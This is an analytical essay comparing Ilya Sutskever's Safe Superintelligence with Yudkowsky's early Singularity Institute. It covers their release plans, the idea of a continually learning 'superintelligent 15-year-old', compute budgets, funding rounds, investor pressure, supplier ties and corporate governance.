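Sutskever said only that his change of mind "may back-propagate" into SSI's plans. (Developers use backpropagation to work out how to adjust a neural network after an error.) In September 2024, he had told Reuters that he could not give a definitive plan for an AI as smart as a human. By November 2025, he was also unsure about releasing weaker systems.

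His own forecast makes a change of plan more likely. He expected an AI that can learn as well as a human, and then become superhuman, in 5 to 20 years, or roughly between 2030 and 2045. He had said that long timelines might change the plan, and the later part of that range is surely long enough to count. A company could perhaps show the world nothing until 2030, but it would be extraordinary to do so until 2045.

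### A superintelligence that still has to learn

Sutskever thinks the term AGI has given people the wrong idea of what to build. He said it became popular as a reaction to narrow AI, such as chess programs that can beat a world champion but do nothing else. Pre-training, in which developers train a model on an enormous amount of text, then seemed to be the way to build AGI, because more of it makes a model better at almost everything. But by that standard, he said, "a human being is not an AGI". People have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, which they make up for through continual learning, the ability to go on learning from experience.

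Sutskever therefore imagined SSI's product as "a superintelligent 15-year-old" who is a great student and very eager but doesn't know much. The company would send it out to become a programmer or a doctor. Deploying it would involve a period of trial and error, "as opposed to you dropping the finished thing". Patel asked whether he meant a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how, and Sutskever said yes.

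Patel then pointed out that copies of such a system, unlike a human student, could work in many jobs at once and combine what they had learned. The model could become able to do every job in the economy, and so become superintelligent in the ordinary sense, without the recursive self-improvement on which Yudkowsky's seed AI depended. Sutskever agreed that widespread use might bring very rapid economic growth, though he found the speed hard to predict. Later he argued that different companies' systems would specialise, because a company would not want to use the compute and gather the experience needed to catch up in a field that a rival had already mastered. Patel doubted that this would stop a company that released its learner well before anyone else. Sutskever called that a valid argument and said only that he had a strong intuition that things would go differently.

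The 15-year-old would not meet the ordinary definition of superintelligence on its first day because it could not yet do a doctor's job, so SSI would be releasing a weaker system first. It would already meet Sutskever's definition, which depends on how fast a system learns. Under his definition, SSI could keep its promise while releasing a system that knows less medicine than a medical student.

This makes the promise rather easy to stretch, because a company could excuse almost any disappointing model by saying it had not learned enough yet. Testers could check the claim fairly by giving the system and some able human beginners the same unfamiliar jobs, then comparing how much time and instruction each needed to do them well. A system that was no faster than the people would be hard to call a superintelligence in either sense. SSI has not published a test of this kind or said how fast would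 be fast enough.

SSI would still keep its original promise to release no weaker system before this learner. But the plan to build a safe superintelligence in peace and then present it to the world has largely gone, because much of what the system knows and does would develop after its release. This also makes SSI's approach less different from OpenAI's. SSI, too, would release an imperfect system, watch it make mistakes and correct them, but it would start later and with a more powerful system.

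The learner would also be difficult to test for safety, because it would keep changing after it was tested and released. Eliabayev, an AI consultant whom Globes interviewed about SSI, warned that constant learning might change a model's nature unexpectedly. If copies pooled their learning, a bad lesson from one job might reach all of them. So the company would need some assurance that the system would stay safe no matter what it learned later or from whom.

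A 15-year-old who wants to become a doctor trains under supervision for many years, and any mistakes are those of one person. SSI could similarly start with a few copies of its learner in low-risk jobs, review what they had learned before sharing it with other copies, and keep the ability to pause them. These steps would be sensible and would give "gradual release" a definite meaning. Sutskever told Patel that gradualism would be part of any plan, but did not describe the stages.

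### The August 2026 rumour

For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, SSI seemed about to release its first model. In early August, the investor Gavin Baker said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that the company planned to release it that month. Baker founded Atreides Management, which has invested in SSI.

Other people soon added to the story. On 25 August, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, wrote that he had just received access to a new model, which he did not name, and that it would be the most important release of the year. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, connected his post with SSI partly because a16z is also an SSI investor. Andrew Curran, an AI news commentator, passed on what he called an unverified rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning.

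The next day, Globes reported, again citing Baker, that SSI intended to launch a language model by early the following week. It added that some unnamed experts believed SSI had already launched the model in secret and that people close to Sutskever were testing it. A University of Toronto researcher had also written about using a model from an anonymous company, amazed that it seemed to know everything the researcher had written in the last 15 years.

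Of these sources, only Baker had said under his own name that SSI would release a model, and SSI itself said nothing. Casado and the Toronto researcher described models without naming a company, and commentators assumed they meant SSI. As an investor, Baker may well have known SSI's plans, but he also stood to gain from excitement about them.

No launch followed in August or by early December. SSI may have planned a release and then postponed it, so Baker did not necessarily make it up, but there is no good evidence that the company had a model ready. The descriptions in the press did match Sutskever's interests. According to Globes, SSI's apparent method would let a model update its weights, the internal numbers that determine how it responds, while it reads a document. Existing models lose the new information when the conversation ends. If SSI had released such a model, people would have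 argued about whether it was the promised learner or an ordinary product with an unusually good memory.

### Will SSI show anything soon?

After the rumour failed to come true, FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026 from 38% to 8%. The main reason it gives, in *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, is SSI's 28 months of silence. Baker's claim was also second-hand, and the forecast counts only what SSI itself makes public, so a leak would not count.

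The forecasters also thought that SSI was just starting to scale up. NVIDIA (2026) had announced in July that its chips would increase SSI's compute by an order of magnitude, and Sutskever had said that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up". Large training runs take a long time, so FutureSearch considers a release in 2027 far more plausible than a hurried one in the last weeks of 2026. This reasoning is sensible, but a company can buy a lot of compute for research without intending to release anything.

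FutureSearch puts the chance that SSI will have shown nothing by the end of 2028 at 42%, the most likely single outcome. Together with its 8% chance that SSI shows something in 2026, this implies that if SSI shows nothing this year, it has a roughly 54% chance of showing something in the next two. The most likely first release is a research publication or a public demonstration, at 30%. FutureSearch regards a technical report as the easiest option for a company that promised no product cycles, and as a way to show progress without giving anyone a model. A hosted model, which SSI would run on its own computers for outsiders to use, gets 21%, an enterprise product 4% and a consumer product 3%.

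One of the reasons for these forecasts relies on a wrong date. FutureSearch says that Sutskever's softer line on releases keeps the 2026 estimate above zero, but it dates the Patel interview to July 2026, the same month as the Nvidia deal. That makes it look as though Sutskever became more open to a release just as he obtained the compute for a big new model. The interview actually appeared eight months earlier, and SSI released nothing for a full year after he said that his mind was changing. The interview is still evidence that the company might give up the straight shot at some point, but it is weaker evidence about when.

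The forecasters expect SSI to catch up with the frontier labs in about April 2031 and to show the public nothing before then, which is hard to reconcile with a 58% chance that SSI will show something by the end of 2028. They think outsiders will learn of its model from leaks and expert assessments, as happened with Anthropic's unreleased model Mythos.

But if the date of 2031 is about right, any model SSI releases before 2029 will probably be weaker than its rivals' best, and certainly not a superintelligence. A paper or a demonstration would be consistent with the straight shot, but releasing the hosted model or either kind of product would not. Those last three outcomes together make up 28% of the forecast.

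## A small team and a research breakthrough

SSI will build superintelligence only if a few exceptional people with the right idea can outdo organisations many times their size. The Singularity Institute relied on the same premise, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky thought a few people could write a program that would then do most of the work of improving itself. Sutskever thinks the whole industry is missing an idea that a small team could find.

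### The Singularity Institute's cheap seed AI

In September 2000 Samantha Atkins, a member of a mailing list where Yudkowsky discussed his plans, warned him that the leader of the greatest project in human history would have to learn to motivate people. Yudkowsky replied that the project would not be that grand. He expected the seed AI to cost less in total than a typical large corporation's Y2K projects, which prepared its computers for the year 2000. He needed only a "rather small number" of people to understand the plan, and he thought most of them would understand it immediately.

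About 40 minutes later Yudkowsky sent a correction. He wrote that "expect" was probably too strong and "currently visualize" might be closer. The better he understood AI, the fewer resources he pictured using, but for all he knew the curve would turn upwards "thirty seconds after the project actually initiates". His comparison makes the Y2K repairs sound cheaper than they were. Some of the largest companies each spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them, and the institute never had money on that scale.

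He had lowered his estimate of the hardware too. In January 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked out how to build the seed AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He argued that because neurons run at only about 200 steps a second, the brain has to use enormous numbers of them at once to think at a useful speed, while a fast computer could do the same work one step after another. He therefore cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude. If he started from the 10^17 operations per second mentioned in the same message, the new figure was between 10^13 and 10^14, which is less than a single modern AI chip can do.

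The argument gives a reason to think that a computer could manage with less than the brain uses, but it doesn't show how much less. When Atkins asked for evidence and peer review, Yudkowsky answered that he was only making his best guess with the best argument he had.

He had hired no engineers yet. The institute would first get its tax exemption, then finish a design detailed enough for "highly intelligent engineers" to start on, then raise the money and find the engineers. In "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer", a guide for would-be recruits from the early 2000s, he separated tasks that any good programmer could do from those that required a deep understanding of the theory. He warned that there might be few places for people who were not geniuses.

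The institute never assembled this team. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, from 2009, offered recruits work on decision theory, academic papers, a wiki and popular videos. A later strategy post, *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, still treated the team as a goal and said its members should be trustworthy and altruistic as well as highly capable. The post said it was not obvious that the institute should host such a team. The institute's history is therefore poor evidence about what a small team of geniuses could have done, but better evidence that they are hard to recruit on a charity's budget.

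### The size of SSI

SSI has had no trouble paying people, but it had only about 20 employees in March 2025, according to press reports at the time. Another report gave a figure of 50 by July 2025, and Globes wrote in August 2026 that Sutskever had hired more than 50. Either SSI more than doubled in four months and then hardly grew for a year, or at least one of these figures is wrong. Either way, it is far smaller than OpenAI, which employs thousands.

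SSI's founders have looked for much the same qualities in recruits as the institute did. Gross told Reuters in September 2024 that the company spent hours checking whether candidates had good character, and that it cared more about ability than credentials. Each departure also matters more at a company this small. Gross left for Meta the next year, though Sutskever has said nobody else from SSI joined him there.

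### Why Sutskever expects another age of research

Sutskever made his case for a small laboratory most fully in the November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that from 2012 to 2020 researchers tried one idea after another to see what worked. From about 2020 to 2025 they mostly scaled up pre-training, because GPT-3 had shown that a larger model with more data would reliably be better. Companies loved this, he said, because it was a low-risk way to invest. The return on buying more compute and data is roughly predictable, unlike the return on telling researchers to discover something.

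He thinks that period is ending, partly because the supply of text to train on is finite. He also doubts that another hundredfold increase in size would transform models, since they are already so large. Companies have begun to put more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward good results. He is reluctant to call this scaling and asks instead whether it is the most productive use of the compute. He concludes that the field is back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

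Sutskever expressed an early form of this view before he founded SSI. In April 2023, while still OpenAI's chief scientist, he said in Stanford eCorner's *The Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that much of the earlier progress had come from scaling and that things would change a little. His reason then was more practical: large training runs had come to require more time and infrastructure. In Reuters' *Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup*, from September 2024, he went further and said that the formula itself would change.

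He said scaling "sucked out all the air in the room". Everyone did the same thing, and there are now more companies than ideas. He told Patel that research can stall for lack of ideas or for lack of the means to test them. In the 1990s, people had good ideas, but their computers were too small to produce convincing results. Today computers are large enough to test most ideas, so research is limited by a shortage of ideas, which a small company can have as easily as a large one.

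His evidence is that past breakthroughs needed little hardware. He and his colleagues trained AlexNet on two GPUs, the graphics chips on which most AI runs. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, was developed in 2017 on 8 to 64 GPUs. He guessed that 64 of those would equal about two of today's.

These examples support part of his claim, since they show that a discovery can take little compute. But he picked them because they succeeded, and nobody has counted the ideas that looked just as good on a few chips and failed on a thousand. Patel pointed out that the transformer became the standard only after people had validated it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. The small team that found the transformer was also at Google, which could presumably have given it more chips if it had needed them. Of his examples, only AlexNet came from a few people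 at a university.

### The idea that is missing

Sutskever wants to find a way to make models generalise, that is, do well in situations unlike those in their training. He told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this the most fundamental problem. Patel split the problem in two, saying that models need far more examples than a person does and are harder to teach even when examples are plentiful. A researcher can pick up a mentor's way of thinking by talking with them and seeing their code, while a model needs a carefully built series of tasks with rewards.

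Sutskever accepts that people only seem to learn sight and movement from few examples because evolution gave them a head start. He noted that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but that he himself could probably recognise cars well enough to drive at the age of five. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and evolution could not have prepared us for these in particular because our ancestors had no use for them. He concluded that people may have "better machine learning, period".

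Part of the explanation may be a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece can tell that the move was bad without finishing the game. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps and learn nothing until someone grades its answer, while a learner driver can tell immediately how badly the drive is going. But Sutskever thinks a value function is only part of what he is looking for, because it would mainly save time and a model could learn the same things more slowly without one.

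Sutskever has not said what the rest is. He told Patel that he had many opinions about it but that circumstances made it hard to discuss. The more specific descriptions of SSI's technology, such as the August 2026 rumour of a model that updates its weights as it reads, come from other people. Unnamed experts told Globes that SSI had apparently overcome the tendency of earlier attempts to lose information or safety restraints in the process. Sutskever has not confirmed any of this. NVIDIA described a "new research direction" without giving details, though it said it had seen the research before investing.

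Human learning proves that better generalisation is possible, but not that anyone is close to it or that it takes little computing power. Sutskever mentioned that it might take a lot, because human neurons may do more computing than people think. Yudkowsky made the opposite guess in 2001, when he argued that much of the brain's power only makes up for its slowness. If Sutskever's worry is right, a small team could have the right idea and still need a frontier lab's computers to make it work.

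A small team must also decide which idea to pursue, and Sutskever trusts his taste for this. He looks for beauty, simplicity and a correct inspiration from the brain, and when he finds them together he forms what he calls a top-down belief. That belief "sustains you when the experiments contradict you", and he is surely right that a good idea can fail a test merely because of a bug. But the same belief could keep a laboratory working on a wrong idea for years, especially a small one with few people to object. Sutskever's record is the best reason to back his taste over someone else's. His confidence is a weaker reason, since Yudkowsky was also confident in 2000 that he had the main ideas.

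### The compute sum

Patel asked how SSI would know which of 50 ideas was the next transformer without the compute of a frontier lab. Sutskever replied that SSI had raised $3 billion and that its rivals' larger sums were misleading. Much of the rivals' compute goes to inference (running finished models for customers), and they also have to pay for engineers, salespeople and research on product features. Sutskever said that once these are subtracted, "the difference becomes a lot smaller".

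Patel answered that, according to public estimates, OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. He named no source, but the figure is close to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that only about a tenth of this went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest to experiments, artificial training data and other research.

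Both figures exclude inference, so Sutskever cannot close the gap by subtracting it. Even if SSI spent its entire $3 billion on compute over three years and paid its staff from other funds, it would have $1 billion a year, less than a fifth of Patel's estimate for OpenAI. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's research compute would reach about $9 billion in 2025, nine times SSI's yearly amount.

Sutskever's last reply was better. He said that other companies have more lines of work and more kinds of model, so their compute "becomes fragmented". If OpenAI divided $9 billion evenly among nine lines of research, SSI could match any one of them by putting its whole $1 billion into a single line. This is quite believable for a company that makes text, image, video and voice models. However, the advantage would last only until SSI's rivals knew what to concentrate on, because a company like OpenAI can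 move its compute to whatever starts to look promising. SSI also has to split its own budget if it has many ideas to test.

The tenfold increase that Nvidia announced in July 2026 improves SSI's position, though the announcement gives no starting figure or date. *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence* (2026) adds that SSI planned to reach it within twelve months, and that press reports put Nvidia's investment at about $5 billion.

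Rivals have been growing too. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, including inference, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If research takes the same share as in 2025, a little over half, OpenAI would have about $27 billion for it. If SSI spends $1 billion a year, which is a generous assumption, a tenfold increase would bring it to $10 billion, over a third of OpenAI's amount.

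But SSI could not pay for that for long. It had raised a little over $7 billion in total, according to PitchBook data in SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Newer chips do more work per dollar, which would help, but SSI probably started from much less than $1 billion a year. If it spends Nvidia's $5 billion over two years, it will have $2.5 billion a year, and a tenfold increase would mean it started from about $250 million. Its research compute would then have risen from about 3% of OpenAI's to about 9%.

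All these numbers are rough and are calculated as if a dollar bought the same amount of compute every year. On either assumption, though, SSI's relative position improves about threefold rather than tenfold, and by less if OpenAI's budget keeps growing while SSI installs its chips. NVIDIA has also agreed to supply another new laboratory, Thinking Machines Lab, with at least a gigawatt of the same systems.

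With $2.5 billion a year, SSI could test an idea on a scale that would have been very large a few years ago. This fits Sutskever's claim that SSI has enough compute "to convince ourselves and anyone else" that it is right. He conceded in the same answer that more compute helps a company build the best system, especially when everyone uses the same method. So SSI could make a discovery with this much money, but it is hard to see how it would stay ahead afterwards.

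### Are current methods petering out?

If the frontier labs can reach superintelligence by improving their current methods, SSI's missing idea matters much less. Sutskever predicted that those methods would "go some distance and then peter out". He later clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements but that something important would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). He also expected companies to earn enormous revenue even while stalling. The prediction is hard to refute because it allows for both continued improvement and high revenue, but the events of 2026 are relevant to it.

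In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answers to certain hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Anthropic's model Claude found the proof with Alpöge's guidance.

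These proofs count against the idea that large companies have run out of ideas, because their models have now produced ideas that human specialists had missed for decades. The proofs are weaker evidence about generalisation. Mathematics suits current methods unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof, so developers can grade a huge number of attempts without human help. A model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may still be slower than a new employee at learning how a particular office works.

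METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. On this estimate, progress has so far sped up rather than petered out. But the estimate covers well-specified tasks, where Sutskever would expect current models to do best. Outsiders also cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

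Sutskever's strongest support comes from Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of his rival Anthropic, who wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms, rather than more compute, have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had usually estimated. So Sutskever was largely right that ideas would matter more than another enormous training run. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true, because researchers use compute to find out which algorithms work. Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI used only a tenth of its research compute for final training runs is consistent with this.

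This evidence suggests that Sutskever may well be right that the age of research has returned, but he seems less likely to be right about who will do it, because the research appears to be happening inside the companies with the largest computers. The evidence also suggests that "current methods" keep changing. If Anthropic changes its algorithms every few months, it could reach good generalisation gradually, and nobody would be able to say when the old approach had stopped yielding progress.

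The past year hasn't disproved Sutskever's forecast of 5 to 20 years, but it was unlikely to, since the earliest date in that range is late 2030. He didn't explain how he arrived at the range, which is wide enough to fit both an early breakthrough and a long period of frustration. If automated research keeps speeding up progress and current methods are sufficient, the later dates look unlikely, and even 2030 might be too late an estimate. But if those methods lack something essential, doubling the pace of progress with them doesn't tell us much about when someone will find it. A model that could learn an unfamiliar job as quickly as a capable person would be much better evidence than another proof.

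### Who gains from automated research

AI agents that do research could make up for SSI's shortage of people. Fifty researchers who each directed a hundred agents would have 5,000 assistants, which would need far less management than 5,000 employees. That would weaken the objection that a small laboratory has too few people to try everything.

But agents and their experiments run on compute, so a company that used to need more employees now needs more chips, and SSI has fewer chips than its rivals. The frontier labs can also use their best models internally before selling them, or never sell them. SSI would have to rent the models its competitors chose to release or build its own agents. As far as the public evidence shows, the speed-up that METR measured is at Anthropic.

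When Patel asked what anyone would gain from a million copies of Sutskever on a server, Sutskever said he expected diminishing returns "because you want people who think differently". He thinks language models are very alike because companies pre-train them on the same data. If a thousand agents all have the same few ideas, a small group of people with an unusual one could still beat them. But Sutskever also suggested that agents would have an incentive to try something different if they competed on a problem and could see one another's work. A frontier lab could run far more of these competing agents than SSI could.

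Hanson raised a related doubt in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools were so good at improving one another that it could keep them to itself and outgrow the rest of the world. He thought this very unlikely, because companies get most of their improvements from other people. METR's finding at Anthropic, that AI is helping to build better AI, is a mild version of UberTool, and Hanson would presumably have expected less of it. Yet it appeared in a large company with many customers and a lot of compute, rather than in anything like Yudkowsky's basement.

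Small companies do have one advantage. Epoch AI points out that if most of the money goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what worked can repeat it for a fraction of the cost. SSI could copy its rivals' discoveries cheaply whenever they leak, but a frontier lab that learned SSI's method could apply it with perhaps ten times the compute. A breakthrough might therefore give SSI only a short lead, unless the method is very hard to guess or SSI is already close to superintelligence when others find out.

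SSI also has to last long enough to make a breakthrough. At a spending rate of $2.5 billion a year, Nvidia's $5 billion would run out around mid-2028, more than two years before the earliest date in Sutskever's forecast. Unless SSI slows its spending or finds something to sell, it will need more money from its investors.

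## Insulation from commercial pressure

SSI's founders wrote in 2024 that their business model would shield the research from short-term commercial pressure, but the company will need outside funding for years. Commercial pressure can come from customers who want better products, investors who want a return, compute suppliers with their own interests, and rivals who want to hire SSI's staff or buy the company. By selling nothing, SSI avoids pressure from customers but does little to reduce the rest. It also becomes more dependent on its investors, because it has no revenue to fall back on if they lose patience.

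### How SSI raised its money

In September 2024 SSI announced that it had raised $1 billion from the venture capital firms a16z, Sequoia, DST Global and SV Angel, and from the investment partnership NFDG. Gross was then chief executive of SSI and also ran NFDG with Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. SSI declined to give its valuation. The commonly cited figure of $5 billion comes from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Vet Sutskever's Startup Reportedly Raises $1 Billion*.

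Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion* (2024) reports that the funding was all in cash. AI start-ups often take part of their funding as credits for an investor's data centres, which ties them to one supplier from the start. With cash, SSI could at first buy computing power from any supplier.

The second round came within months. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup*, relayed a Bloomberg report that SSI was raising more than $1 billion at a valuation of over $30 billion, and that the investment firm Greenoaks planned to put in $500 million. By April the round had reached $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, according to Globes' *Ilya Sustkever's SSI declines Meta acquisition offer*. These figures also came from unnamed sources at first, but in November 2025 Sutskever confirmed the $32 billion valuation to Patel and said SSI had raised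 $3 billion in all.

Google's cloud business announced that same April that it would sell SSI access to its tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips Google designs for itself. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* bases its account of the chip deal on an on-the-record interview with a Google manager. Its claim that Nvidia and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had bought shares in SSI comes from a single unnamed source, and all three companies declined to comment.

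The partnership of 27 July 2026 was much larger. Nvidia and SSI stated that Nvidia had made a "substantial investment", and that SSI would get Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems and increase its compute by an order of magnitude. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that SSI, in a post on X, said this increase would happen within 12 months. Neither company disclosed the sum. Bloomberg was the first to report $5 billion, and a person briefed on the deal gave Seetharaman of Reuters the same figure. Two people also told Seetharaman that the companies had put the deal together within weeks. The three rounds add up to $8 billion, although Globes gave a total of $7 billion a month later.

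### What the investors need back

If the $32 billion valuation included the new money, as such figures usually do, investors got 6.25% of the company for their $2 billion. For them to make ten times their money, SSI would have to be worth $320 billion.

That assumes SSI never issues another share, and it already has. Nobody has published the price Nvidia paid, but if it put in $5 billion at the old valuation of $32 billion, SSI would then be worth $37 billion and the investors from 2025 would own about 5.4% of it. The company would have to reach $370 billion before they made ten times their money. If Nvidia paid a higher price, it diluted them less. Each time SSI sells more shares to pay for research, it raises the valuation it must reach to give them that return.

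The investors from 2024 are in a more comfortable position. Their $1 billion bought a fifth of the company if the reported $5 billion valuation is right. Seven months later, in April 2025, that fifth was worth about $6 billion, although SSI had not sold anything. The gain is only on paper, since SSI's shares do not trade on any exchange.

Investors can find SSI a reasonable bet even at these prices. If a company with a safe superintelligence would be worth $10 trillion, a 1% chance of that is worth $100 billion, about three times SSI's 2025 valuation. An investor who thinks this way has little reason to push for a chatbot, which would earn very little by comparison and take up the researchers' time. But the same investor would want SSI to build superintelligence before a rival does. SSI's investors may therefore press for speed more than for products, and speed is the greater threat to its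 promise to keep safety ahead.

Sutskever has not publicly told investors how they will get their money back. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, he replied, "Right now, we just focus on the research," and "the answer to that question will reveal itself." He thought there would be lots of possible answers. He is probably right that a superintelligence would find buyers, but investors can't predict when.

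Gross was more definite while he ran the company. He told Reuters that SSI wanted investors who supported its mission (Business Day, 2024), and Capital Brief quotes him as saying that this meant "a couple of years" of research and development before bringing the product to market. Those two years ended in September 2026. A few weeks earlier, Globes reported that some of SSI's investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a launch. This is weak evidence, because the article names no source for the claim and also reported the launch that never happened. Still, some investors may well have taken Gross's estimate seriously.

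Venture capital funds also usually have to return money to their investors after about ten years. A fund that bought SSI shares in 2024 could comfortably wait until 2030, the earliest date in Sutskever's forecast, but would struggle to wait until 2045, the latest. It could sell its shares sooner if it could still find a buyer.

### Suppliers with interests of their own

In July 2025, SSI told its staff and investors, "We have the compute." A year later it wanted ten times as much. Levy, quoted by Dina, said of the Nvidia deal that deep learning happens "when a small, cracked team operates a big computer". A company that believes this can go without customers for a long time, but it still depends on the companies that make its computers.

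Two of Reuters' sources said in 2025 that SSI was doing most of its research on Google's chips. Google is an awkward supplier for SSI because it also owns Google DeepMind, one of the laboratories SSI hopes to beat. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly owns part of SSI as well. There is no sign that Google has used SSI's dependence against it, but if chips ran short, Google would have an obvious reason to supply its own researchers first.

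Nvidia's systems give SSI a second source of chips, which should make it less dependent on a single supplier. But Sutskever called the deal a "big bet on the Vera Rubin platform", and moving a large project from one maker's chips to another's takes a lot of engineering. SSI has also agreed to work with Nvidia on the design of its present and future systems, which is a small departure from working only on superintelligence.

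On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) described a wider worry about Nvidia's practice of financing its own customers. Nvidia was reportedly considering a $250 billion guarantee for an OpenAI data centre and, separately, financing OpenAI's purchase of $350 billion in chips. In a circular deal like this, the supplier funds the customer's purchases from it, and if either company gets into trouble, so does the other.

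Nvidia might like such a deal because it could recover much of its reported $5 billion investment through sales to SSI. Axios puts Nvidia's profit margin at 75%. If SSI spent the whole $5 billion on Nvidia's systems, Nvidia would make about $3.75 billion in profit, so its stake would have cost it about $1.25 billion, the cost of making the systems. SSI will spend some of the money on other things, so the true figure is higher, but Globes also thought Nvidia would probably recover its investment through chip sales.

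This makes Nvidia a fairly patient investor, because it can profit from SSI before SSI has anything to sell. It also gives Nvidia an interest in SSI needing more and more chips. SSI is a small customer, since $5 billion is only 2% of the guarantee that Nvidia was considering for OpenAI. SSI's founders don't have to meet the demands of thousands of customers, but two suppliers can now slow their research by delivering late.

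### Meta's offer

In 2025 Meta tried to buy SSI and, separately, to hire Sutskever. He turned down both offers, according to *Meta tried to buy Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, now hiring its CEO* (Hemmadi, 2025), which summarises reports by CNBC and The Information. Meta then opened talks to hire Gross and Friedman and to buy out their fund, NFDG. The fund had invested in SSI's first round, so buying all of its holdings would have given Meta a small stake in SSI.

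Gross left SSI on 29 June. A few days later, Sutskever wrote to staff and investors that SSI was flattered by the attention of would-be buyers but "focused on seeing our work through". Gross wrote that he expected "miracles to follow" at SSI, according to CTech's *We know what to do*.

That November, Patel asked Sutskever why SSI's chief executive would leave if the company was making breakthroughs. Sutskever answered that SSI had been raising money at a $32 billion valuation when Meta offered to acquire it. "I said no," he told Patel, but Gross "in some sense said yes" and so got "a lot of near-term liquidity", meaning money he could spend soon rather than shares he might sell one day.

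This account fits the press reports and is quite believable, though Sutskever had an incentive to attribute the departure to money rather than to doubts about the research. Gross has not publicly cited such doubts. The answer also shows a weakness in the straight shot. Researchers at a company with no product hold shares whose value depends on a distant success, while a rival can offer them cash now. SSI can raise salaries, but that leaves less money for compute.

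CTech reports that Meta had by then paid $14.3 billion for nearly half of Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and had in effect hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, who became Meta's chief AI officer. A refusal to sell therefore does little to stop a rich company from hiring the people it wants, and SSI has few people to lose. SSI has come through this fairly well so far, losing one co-founder, who was mainly an investor and manager, when Meta also wanted its chief scientist.

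### Who can say no

Capital Brief describes SSI as a traditional for-profit business, in contrast to OpenAI's more complicated structure. As far as outsiders can tell, no charter requires SSI's owners to put safety first or forbids them to sell. SSI has never published its agreements with investors or a breakdown of voting rights.

*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) describes three safeguards that OpenAI had and most start-ups lack: a nonprofit parent that controlled the business, a cap on returns for investors and employees, and a legal framework that required managers to put safety before profit. OpenAI's charter also has an "assist clause", under which OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project in the late stages of AGI development and help it instead (Future of Life Institute, 2026). SSI has not announced any comparable measures.

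OpenAI also had to answer to Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, who represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. That role gave her standing to review OpenAI's plans to restructure (Delaware News, 2025). No official has that role for an ordinary company like SSI.

SSI's protection from commercial pressure rests mostly on Sutskever himself. In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect the directors, who can replace the chief executive. Founders can keep control by holding shares with extra votes, and Sutskever may have done so. His remark "I said no" suggests that the decision about Meta was his, or that his investors were content to follow him. But a personal veto depends on his judgement and may not outlast his time at the company. He also knows how quickly control can change hands, because he helped to remove Altman from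 OpenAI and saw him return within a week.

### The institute's donors

The Singularity Institute was a charity, so it had no shares to sell or investors to repay. According to Timelines, it began accepting donations in April 2001, once it had its tax exemption. Thiel offered to match donations in the winter of 2005–2006, and he and his foundation were important donors for about a decade from then. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans matched up to $125,000 in donations in the winter of 2010–2011.

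The best source on the institute's finances is a set of notes from an interview that GiveWell's Karnofsky held with its staff in early 2011. They estimated that the institute spent about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel, which was between a third and a half of the total. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, and some of the researchers got room, board and $1,500 a month.

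The Singularity Institute was such a small charity that losses a company would hardly notice could badly hurt it. In 2009 two former employees stole $118,803, nearly a fifth of that year's receipts. Its staff told Holden Karnofsky that a project to build a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year once they had the right team and had done the groundwork. At $5 million a year, the $1 billion SSI raised in its first round would have funded that project for 200 years.

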